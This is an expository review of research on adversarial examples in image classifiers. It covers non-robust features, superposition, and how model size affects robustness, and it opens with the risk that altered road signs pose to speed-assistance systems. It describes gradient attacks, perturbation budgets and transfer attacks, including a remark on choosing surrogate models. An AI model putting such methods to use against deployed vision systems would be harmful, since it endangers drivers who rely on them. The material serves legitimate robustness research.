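European rules now require every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which gives roadside signs priority over maps. An altered sign can therefore affect far more cars than it could when McAfee ran its test. If the system reads a limit that is too high, it stops warning a driver who is speeding. If it reads one that is too low, it gives false warnings, which may lead drivers to ignore it or switch it off. A single misreading should seldom be dangerous by itself, because the driver can override the system. Speed assistance relies on the number on the sign, but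 the largest test on production cars did not include any attack that changes one number into another.

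## Training on relabelled images: is the weakness learned from the data?

If every network has its own random flaws, it is hard to explain why a perturbation transfers from one network to another, such as from a public detector to one of the production cars. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the flaws come from the training images. They argued that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label. Networks trained on similar photographs learn to use the same patterns, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

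This idea has a testable consequence. Suppose a perturbation makes a network label a photo of a cat "deer". If the perturbation contains real information about deer, a second network should be able to learn something about deer from cat photos perturbed this way.

### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter the training images. They chose a new class for each image and ran a 100-step gradient attack that pushed the network's answer towards that class, within an L2 budget of 0.5. If the change is spread evenly over the image, each colour value can move by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then relabelled each image with its new class, so a normal-looking photograph of a cat might be labelled "ship".

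They made two versions of this training set, one with the new classes drawn at random and the other with every label moved to the next class on the list, so cats became "deer" and deer became "dog". They trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and measured their accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
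| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The baseline is less clear for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine unequal groups. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original categories, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent if the test set has the same number of photographs in each category. The altered labels would not teach a network to always answer "dog", but the CIFAR-10 figures are still easier to interpret.

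The shifted labels are the stricter test. A network that learned from the visible shapes would label test cats "deer" and score close to zero. A network can label them "cat" only by using the faint patterns that the perturbations added to other images. The network trained on shifted labels gave the right label to 43.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label to only 16.2 per cent, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the shapes.

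As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which small changes to an image seldom fool. Training on those images gave 5.8 per cent accuracy on the correct labels and 65.5 per cent on the shifted ones. The useful information therefore came from perturbations that fool ordinary networks, not from the relabelling itself.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) tested the idea further by leaving a whole class of photographs out of the altered training set. A network trained without any photographs of cats could still recognise clean cats. It tended to label clean frogs "truck", the class towards which the attack had pushed the frog images, so it had learned from visible shapes as well.

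### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average over (x, y) of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

which means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this is still true after the worst perturbation in the allowed set S:

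average over (x, y) of [ the minimum over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified images, but not reliably after an attacker makes changes allowed by the set S. Ordinary training lowers the loss using any feature that predicts the label, even one a person wouldn't notice. Whether a feature is robust also depends on which changes S includes. For example, the redness of a stop sign survives small pixel changes but not a large sticker.

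The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than intended. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one may count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that such mixtures can't explain the shifted-label result, because a perturbation would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label.

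In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations in its last layer before the class scores. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the rebuilt image the training image's label. Because the starting image was chosen without regard to that label, any feature the robust network ignored should no longer predict it. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adding adversarial perturbations.

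| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean test images | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

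Changing only the images made a network with ordinary training somewhat robust, and the last row shows that rebuilding the images doesn't have this effect by itself. But the network still lacked much of the robust network's resistance, especially at the larger perturbation limit.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the stronger AutoAttack. At the same L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 18.9 per cent, close to the original figure. Under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, they reported 12.4 per cent. That budget allows a larger L2 change, about 0.87, so some of the drop is unsurprising. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust. Their figures support this better than they support the stronger claim that the rebuilt images contain no robust features.

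### Ten thousand weak cues

A year earlier, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a simple case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* in which a learner should use fragile features. The label is +1 or −1. One strong cue equals the label 95 per cent of the time, and each of many weak cues is a random number with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

Take 10,000 weak cues with η = 0.03. The sign of a single cue matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of

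1/√10,000 = 0.01

When the label is +1, this average is centred on 0.03, three standard deviations above zero. Its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time, so a learner trained to maximise accuracy should rely more on the weak cues than on the strong one.

Now an attacker moves every weak cue by 0.06 against the label. This is tiny next to each cue's spread of 1, but it moves the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.1 per cent. As in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, many small changes add up. Here, though, the data justify every weight, and the attack works because the learner relies on cues that do help predict the label.

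Using both kinds of cue doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the strong cue points to +1 and the weak cues point to −1. Without an attacker, the strong cue is almost always wrong in this case, so an accurate classifier should answer −1. But an attacker can produce the same combination whenever the label is +1 and the strong cue is right, and then −1 is the wrong answer. The strong cue is right 19 times as often as it is wrong (95 per cent against 5). Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model, a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from. Adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the weak cues and has 95 per cent accuracy with or without the attack.

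The pattern also appeared in a test on MNIST digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one gave them none. An ordinary classifier trained only on the strongly related pixels was more robust than one trained on all the pixels, but less accurate on unperturbed images.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shifted inputs in the model are not proper adversarial examples under its own definition. The objection has some force because the shift makes the weak cues look exactly like those of the other class, and the model includes no observer who could identify the input's true class, whereas a person can still see the cat in an altered photograph.

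*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, because real images of different classes in standard collections are far enough apart for a classifier to achieve both. Ordinary training might still not find such a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust boundary exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one because a non-robust feature also predicts the label.

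### More data for robust learning

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a case in which more data can remove the conflict, unlike in the weak-cue model. Each input has d values, and the two classes have opposite average patterns with random noise added. They proved that a single labelled example can be enough for 99 per cent accuracy on clean inputs, while robust accuracy can require a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, whatever the learning method.

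An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each with an average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner takes one example from the first class and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. The noise mostly cancels when the 10,000 products are added, so the classifier gets more than 99.9 per cent of new inputs right. But each weight is mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of that noise by moving every value by about 0.25 in the worst direction, which reduces accuracy to about half. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks tenfold, and the attacker has to move every value by about 1 for the same effect.

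The two models therefore describe different weaknesses. The attacker exploits correct weights in the weak-cue model, but in this one exploits weights that the learner estimated from too little data.

Schmidt and colleagues found signs of the same shortage when they trained networks on real images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all of its attacked training images but only 47 per cent of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87 per cent. On a collection of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, accuracy on clean images stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy on attacked images did.

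The kind of data matters too. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other undoes most small perturbations. Adding such a step to the network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to learn robustly on MNIST, but a similar step made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

Ilyas and colleagues say their account explains the need for extra data, since a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image. Some of the extra images may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a perturbation changes the network's answer. Measuring instability requires no labels, and unlabelled images improved robust accuracy in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However,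 *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more data can also reduce a robust model's accuracy on clean images.

### Why perturbations transfer

In the weak-cue model, the best attack depends only on how the cues relate to the label, so moving each cue against the label fools every classifier that uses the cues, including one trained on entirely different examples. If image networks work the same way, a network that learns more from another network's perturbations should also be easier to fool with them.

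Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on clean test images. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned more from the perturbed images were also fooled more often. Five architectures are a small sample, but the results could easily have contradicted the prediction.

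Li and colleagues found a limit to this kind of transfer when they compared networks trained on labels with networks trained by self-supervision, where the task comes from the images themselves, such as filling in a hidden part of a picture. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Training two networks on the same images is therefore not enough to make them share a weakness. Someone choosing a surrogate model might do better to match the target's training method than its architecture.

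### Perturbations that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful features, but not that all of them do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make some that don't. He trained one target network and ten others on CIFAR-10, and looked for perturbations that would fool the target but leave the others' answers correct:

minimise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(θᵢ, x + δ, y)

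Here θ stands for the target network's weights and θᵢ for those of the other ten networks. A pattern that really indicates the new class t should also push the other networks towards t, so the second term discourages such patterns.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows his results for a budget of 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
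|---|---|---|
| Target network gives the chosen label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained network gives the chosen label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Trained on the perturbed images: accuracy on right labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Trained on the perturbed images: accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but another network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from them. The perturbations also rarely fooled other networks, which fits the view that perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same features.

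Under the ordinary attack, Nakkiran's network followed the visible shapes more often than the faint patterns (40.4 per cent against 23.7), whereas the original network of Ilyas and colleagues did the opposite. With an L2 budget of 2.5, Nakkiran's figures were 27.3 per cent for the shapes and 33.2 for the patterns. The faint patterns were useful in every case, but how often a network follows them rather than the shapes appears to depend on the attack and the training set-up.

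Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, contains no fragile features under any sensible definition. The images are all black or all white with a little noise, and one in ten has the wrong label. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. But when he trained a deep network until it fitted nearly all 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training early, the network was robust. Overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin had suspected three years before, is clearly the cause here.

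Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing a network's errors would not remove the weakness as long as the network relied on useful but fragile features. This claim is narrower than the original paper's title suggests, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction, calling examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

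Another objection, raised by Goh in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), is that in the version with random labels the attack may slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, which a network could then learn from. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. Images with the new label "cat" are half cats at 1.1 and half dogs at −0.9, so they average 0.1, and those labelled "dog" average −0.1. The feature now weakly predicts the random label. With shifted labels, the images labelled "cat" are all dogs at −0.9, so the feature is strongly linked to the wrong label. Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy in the random version. This is a good reason to give the shifted version more weight, despite its lower scores.

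*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify normal images from a training set of unaltered images whose labels are all wrong. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the information in a model's mistakes. If a moderately accurate model labels green pictures "frog", another network trained on its errors will learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. Learning from wrong labels is therefore not in itself evidence of invisible features. The evidence is that the perturbations change what the network learns, even though they are too small to change what a person sees in the image.

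### Are the features real?

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a network trained on labels, but doubt that these features carry much information about the objects in the images. They trained self-supervised networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, added a simple classifier to each, and compared the accuracy with that of the same method trained on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result across the training methods was 79.1 per cent of normal accuracy for robust features and 30.7 per cent for non-robust ones. On a dataset with 200 classes, the figures were 67.2 and 13.4 per cent.

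They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is reasonable, but it does not refute the relabelling experiment, in which "useful" only means that a feature predicts the label on new images. A pattern can predict labels and still be of little help in filling in the missing part of a photograph. People may also be able to perceive the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them.

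Later work suggests that non-robust features are widespread, and that features which help on average can mislead a network on particular images even without an attacker. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features.

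The relabelling experiment shows that standard image collections contain fragile cues that ordinary networks use. It does not measure what share of adversarial examples depends on those cues, and no one in this debate tested road signs. It also does not show how a network stores the cues it has learned, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) examines as a possible cause of adversarial examples.

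## Superposition: does the weakness come from how networks store features?

The relabelling experiments tested which cues a network learns from its training images. Another explanation of adversarial examples concerns how the network stores those cues in limited space.

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. The output of a layer with 512 units is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The superposition account assumes that a network represents each feature, such as a red rim or a slanting edge, as a direction in this space. The next layer reads out a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. Two features don't affect each other's read-outs if their directions are at right angles, but a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another.

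Far more features could help predict a photograph's label than a network has dimensions, but most photographs lack most of these features. A network can store the extra features along directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, one stored feature can affect the read-out of another, which is called interference. The overlaps can be small because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The interference usually stays small too when few features are present at once.

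### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how superposition arises in very small networks. One network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

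Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. With a₁ to a₅ for the strengths of the features, numbered around the pentagon, the read-out of the first feature is:

a₁ + 0.31(a₂ + a₅) − 0.81(a₃ + a₄)

Suppose the first feature is absent and both its neighbours are at half strength. The read-out is 0.31 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.31, as if the first feature were present at almost a third of full strength.

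This seldom matters in training. If each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, both neighbours are present in only 1 per cent. The network's last step also replaces negative numbers with zero, so the overlaps of −0.81 cause no error when only one feature is present. The network can also subtract 0.31 before that step, which cancels the effect of a single neighbour at full strength. But two neighbours at full strength still leave 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31, and an attacker can produce that combination on purpose.

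Elhage and colleagues describe the trained network as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the harm from interference. In a purely linear network, the harm always outweighs the benefit, so the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Sparse features and the non-linear last step make superposition worthwhile.

The pentagon also shows how much an attacker gains. If we ignore the last step, an attacker might be allowed to change the five strengths by a total L2 size of 0.1. Changing only the first feature moves its read-out by 0.1. Changing all five in proportion to their overlaps (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31) moves it by about 0.16. The squared error is then 2.5 times as large, which is also the number of features per dimension. The two are equal whenever directions of equal length are spread evenly over the available dimensions.

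### Vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues increased superposition by making the features sparser, then attacked the networks with perturbations limited to a tenth of the average input's L2 norm. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because most outputs were stuck at zero, so the researchers calculated the attacks directly from the weights.

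Elhage and colleagues point out that this weakness might remain even with unlimited training data, because superposition would still give the lowest loss. This explanation therefore differs from the one Schmidt and colleagues studied, a shortage of data. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

Making features sparser changes the data as well as how the network stores them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by two researchers at the company Goodfire, therefore also tests whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. The researchers trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, with and without adversarial training, at the same levels of sparsity. Adversarial training reduced both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks they compared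 closely, the one without adversarial training had twice as much interference on average.

Vulnerability did not perfectly track the number of features per dimension. It dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than that number would suggest. The arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

These networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a classification task for *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), which was titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* in 2025. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The researchers could therefore calculate the true label after any perturbation,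 without human judgement. The network had to compress the inputs into fewer numbers than there were classes before scoring each class.

With W for the weights that compress the inputs, and w_s and w_t for the directions of the correct class and the target class, the most damaging L2 perturbation is proportional to:

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

An input from a third class also changes if that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s. The perturbation is determined by the arrangement of the directions, even though it may look arbitrary.

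Attacks that followed the gradient came very close to this prediction. The cosine between the two (1 for identical directions, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But the formula holds for any linear network of this form, with or without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore caution in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

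Experiments that vary the amount of compression provide better evidence. A network with as many dimensions as classes learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks on it failed. Robust accuracy fell steadily when Stevinson and colleagues added classes without adding dimensions.

They also tested whether attacks made for one network would transfer to another. When the inputs were independent of each other, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs of certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33 per cent transferred. A stronger pattern of correlations made every network arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred. Superposition can therefore explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses.

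### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody can count the features in a real image network, so researchers measure superposition indirectly. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and reconstructs each set of activations from a few of them. More superposition should make this reconstruction harder.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* applies this test to versions of ResNet18, a standard ImageNet network, adversarially trained with different budgets. The more robust versions had lower reconstruction errors when the autoencoder used the same number of directions. The two researchers could think of no other explanation, but Shi and colleagues object that the pair did not test possible confounds. For example, adversarial training might make activations simpler in ways that have little to do with overlap.

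Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a repeated-step attack, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. The increase fits the idea that attackers exploit many features at once, though an attack could also activate extra features as a side effect.

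In these tests the researchers changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so the causal evidence on whether it affects robustness comes only from toy models.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated pattern with a different measure. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and used the entropy of these shares to estimate the effective number of features:

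F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. On simple two-class tasks, adversarial training increased F by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it often reduced F, by up to 60 per cent.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness does not always require less superposition. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because their measure, F, also rises when a network uses the same features more evenly. A network could also store more features at less harmful angles.

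Stevinson and colleagues came closer to manipulating superposition in a real classifier. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The attack-pattern column gives the correlation between how strongly successful attacks pushed images towards each class and the pattern predicted from the overlaps. It leaves out the correct and target classes, which would inflate the correlation.

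| Units in the narrow layer | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation with the predicted attack pattern | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

With a very narrow layer, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised its score for "ship" and lowered its score for "horse", much as expected from the overlaps between class directions. The experiment shows that compression changes the form of an attack, but not that compression is why the attack works. According to Shi and colleagues, robustness remained low and roughly flat at all the widths tested, so removing most of the overlap did not protect the network. Features in earlier layers may still have interfered, but the experiment did not measure them.

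Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it. That seems right. Shi and colleagues say it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

### Fragile cues or overlapping storage

The superposition account and the account based on non-robust features make many of the same predictions. Both predict that perturbations will transfer between networks trained on similar images, and that making a network robust will reduce its accuracy somewhat. The superposition account attributes this loss to reduced storage capacity, while the other account attributes it to the network giving up useful cues. The Goodfire paper also offers an explanation for the relabelling experiment. A perturbation towards "deer" may contain combinations of useful features that interfere with each other, and another network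 can learn something about deer from them.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with features that affect the decision.

Each account explains a simple case that is hard to explain with the other. In the task with summed inputs, every input is equally good evidence for its class, and the attacks disappear when the network has enough dimensions, so fragile cues in the data can't be the cause. In the weak-cue model of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier is vulnerable because it adds 10,000 faint cues into one score. It doesn't store the cues, so more storage room would not help. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network but gave other networks nothing useful to learn, seem to fit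 superposition better, since they could exploit an arrangement of feature directions peculiar to that network.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training networks on the same images, with the same useful cues, and varying only how much the stored features overlap. If networks with less overlap were harder to fool, storage would be an important cause, but if they were just as easy to fool, the cues themselves would be the more likely explanation. Bereska and colleagues propose a version of this test using network designs intended to limit superposition, but they have not run it.

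The two causes could also operate together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the same space. He trained toy networks on 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while ordinary training removed none at two of them.

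Elimadi defined "non-robust" features as weak ones, which makes the result less surprising. At the highest sparsity he tested, about three strong features are present at a time, so the attack budget is roughly 1, or five times the largest value of a weak feature. Dropping features this small also adds little squared error. He acknowledges that the set-up only approximates the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which can be highly useful for classification.

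### What a wider network would change

A wider network has more dimensions in which to store features, but it may also learn more features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, provided that the data contained far more features than the network could store. The number of features per dimension stayed the same, so the superposition account predicts little change in vulnerability.

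Extra width should help once the network runs out of useful features to add. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, this happens when there are as many dimensions as classes. Nobody knows how many useful features photographs of road signs contain, or how wide a network would have to be to store them without overlap, so the superposition account does not settle whether larger networks are harder to fool.

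A large layer can also behave like a small one if the network leaves much of its width unused. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional internal representations and without the narrow layer. When they increased the penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted attack pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

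Bereska and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size. They varied the width of simple networks from 8 to 512 units and the width of ResNet-18 from a quarter of normal to double. Adversarial training tended to reduce the effective number of features in narrow simple networks and increase it in wide ones. In ResNet-18 at normal width, the number fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in deep ones, and narrowing the network weakened this pattern. Wide networks may therefore be able to become robust without giving up features.

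But that experiment measured how adversarial training changes the number of features, not whether a wider ordinary model is harder to fool. None of these studies measured both overlap and vulnerability in ordinary image classifiers of increasing size. Attacking models of different sizes can show whether larger ones are harder to fool, but attributing any difference to superposition also requires measuring overlap.

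## Larger ordinary models under attack

Two recent studies compared ordinary models of different sizes, and their results seem to conflict. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) found that three sizes of one network all failed almost completely against an attack that used their gradients. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were much more robust to masks, blur and other distortions. Both studies tested the same three networks, so the choice of models can't explain the difference.

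### A gradient attack on three sizes of DINOv2

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers that other software can use for many tasks. Belousov and colleagues compared versions with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on image retrieval. The system takes a photograph of an Oxford building and ranks a collection of pictures by how closely their lists of numbers match the photograph's. The score, mean average precision, is 100 per cent if all the right pictures come first and close to zero if they are far down the ranking.

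The white-box attack changed the image over 50 steps to turn its list of numbers as far as possible from the original direction, without moving any colour value by more than 3/255. The researchers used three versions: PGD, which repeats the gradient step; MI-FGSM, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps; and SIA, which averages the gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image. The three networks scored between 84 and 89 per cent on clean images and no more than 1.6 per cent under attack.

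Belousov and colleagues conclude that larger capacity alone offers no protection. That is hard to dispute at this budget, but the test could not have detected a moderate benefit, because under an attack much stronger than necessary, even a network twice as hard to fool would score close to zero. The scores under SIA rose with size, from 0.63 to 0.87 to 1.56 per cent, which may reflect such a benefit or chance. Smaller budgets would have been more informative. The size comparison also covers only retrieval. The researchers attacked classification only on the smallest network, where PGD reduced accuracy from 94.9 per cent to zero.

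Size did help once Belousov and colleagues added dithering as a defence. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, which disrupts the perturbation but leaves a grainy image. With three levels per colour, retrieval under SIA recovered to 72.0 per cent on the smallest network, 82.8 on the middle one and 88.9 on the largest, which is about what the largest scored on clean images. The larger networks seem to tolerate the grain better. However, these attacks were computed without the dithering. The smallest network was the only one tested against attackers who knew about the dithering, and its retrieval fell further, to 67.6 per cent.

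### Thirty-six models and fixed distortions

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. All had to classify ImageNet pictures after one of six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent mask of circles, at four levels of opacity
- a more varied set of geometric masks
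- objects cut out and pasted onto a new background
- noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, from a collection called ImageNet-C
- paintings, sketches and embroidery of the same objects, from ImageNet-R

The attack success rate counts any wrong label, but only on images that the model classified correctly before the change. For the last two collections, the researchers estimated the rate from the difference in accuracy. This method underestimated the rate by about 3 points where they could check it.

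They call these black-box attacks because the attacks use no information about the model. The attacks also involve no search for a change that fools a particular model, since every model faced the same set of distortions. In that respect the masks are more like dirt on a sign than like the optimised stickers of 2017.

With p for the number of parameters and n for the number of training images, the average success rate across the six categories, in per cent, roughly followed two lines:

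success = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀ p

success = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀ n

A model with ten times as many parameters was therefore about 13.4 percentage points harder to fool, and one with ten times as much training data about 3.2 points harder. But the larger models also tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so each line may credit one factor with part of the other's effect. Fitting both together gives:

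success = 137.67 − 12.53 log₁₀ p − 0.46 log₁₀ n

The effect of size hardly changes, while most of the effect of data disappears.

The estimate for data is probably too low. Two CLIP models with the same architecture and 428 million parameters differed mainly in their training sets, which held 400 million and 2.5 billion images. Their success rates were 27.1 and 24.3 per cent, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, which is close to the estimate from the simpler line. The source of the images matters too. Two other CLIP models of the same size were each trained on 2 billion images from different collections, and had success rates of 24.0 and 18.5 per cent.

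The size estimate is also rough. Zimmerli and colleagues give no margins of error, and their 36 models differ in architecture and training method as well as size. PaliGemma, the largest, had an average success rate of about 32 per cent, while the line predicts 14 per cent. The line would also reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, which is a good reason not to use it for models larger than those tested.

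The DINOv2 models allow a fairer comparison because they were all trained on the same images. The table combines the two studies. Lower is better in the distortion columns, which show how often distortions caused errors, and higher is better for the retrieval scores.

| DINOv2 parameters | All six distortions, average success | Circle masks, average success | Retrieval, clean | Retrieval, PGD | Retrieval, SIA |
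|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 32.6% | 60.2% | 84.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 86 million | 22.1% | 41.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 300 million | 12.6% | 21.2% | 88.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 1.1 billion | 10.3% | 13.4% | – | – | – |

As models grew from 21 to 300 million parameters, the effect of the distortions fell by more than half, while the effect of PGD did not detectably drop in the test. The last increase in size brought a much smaller gain.

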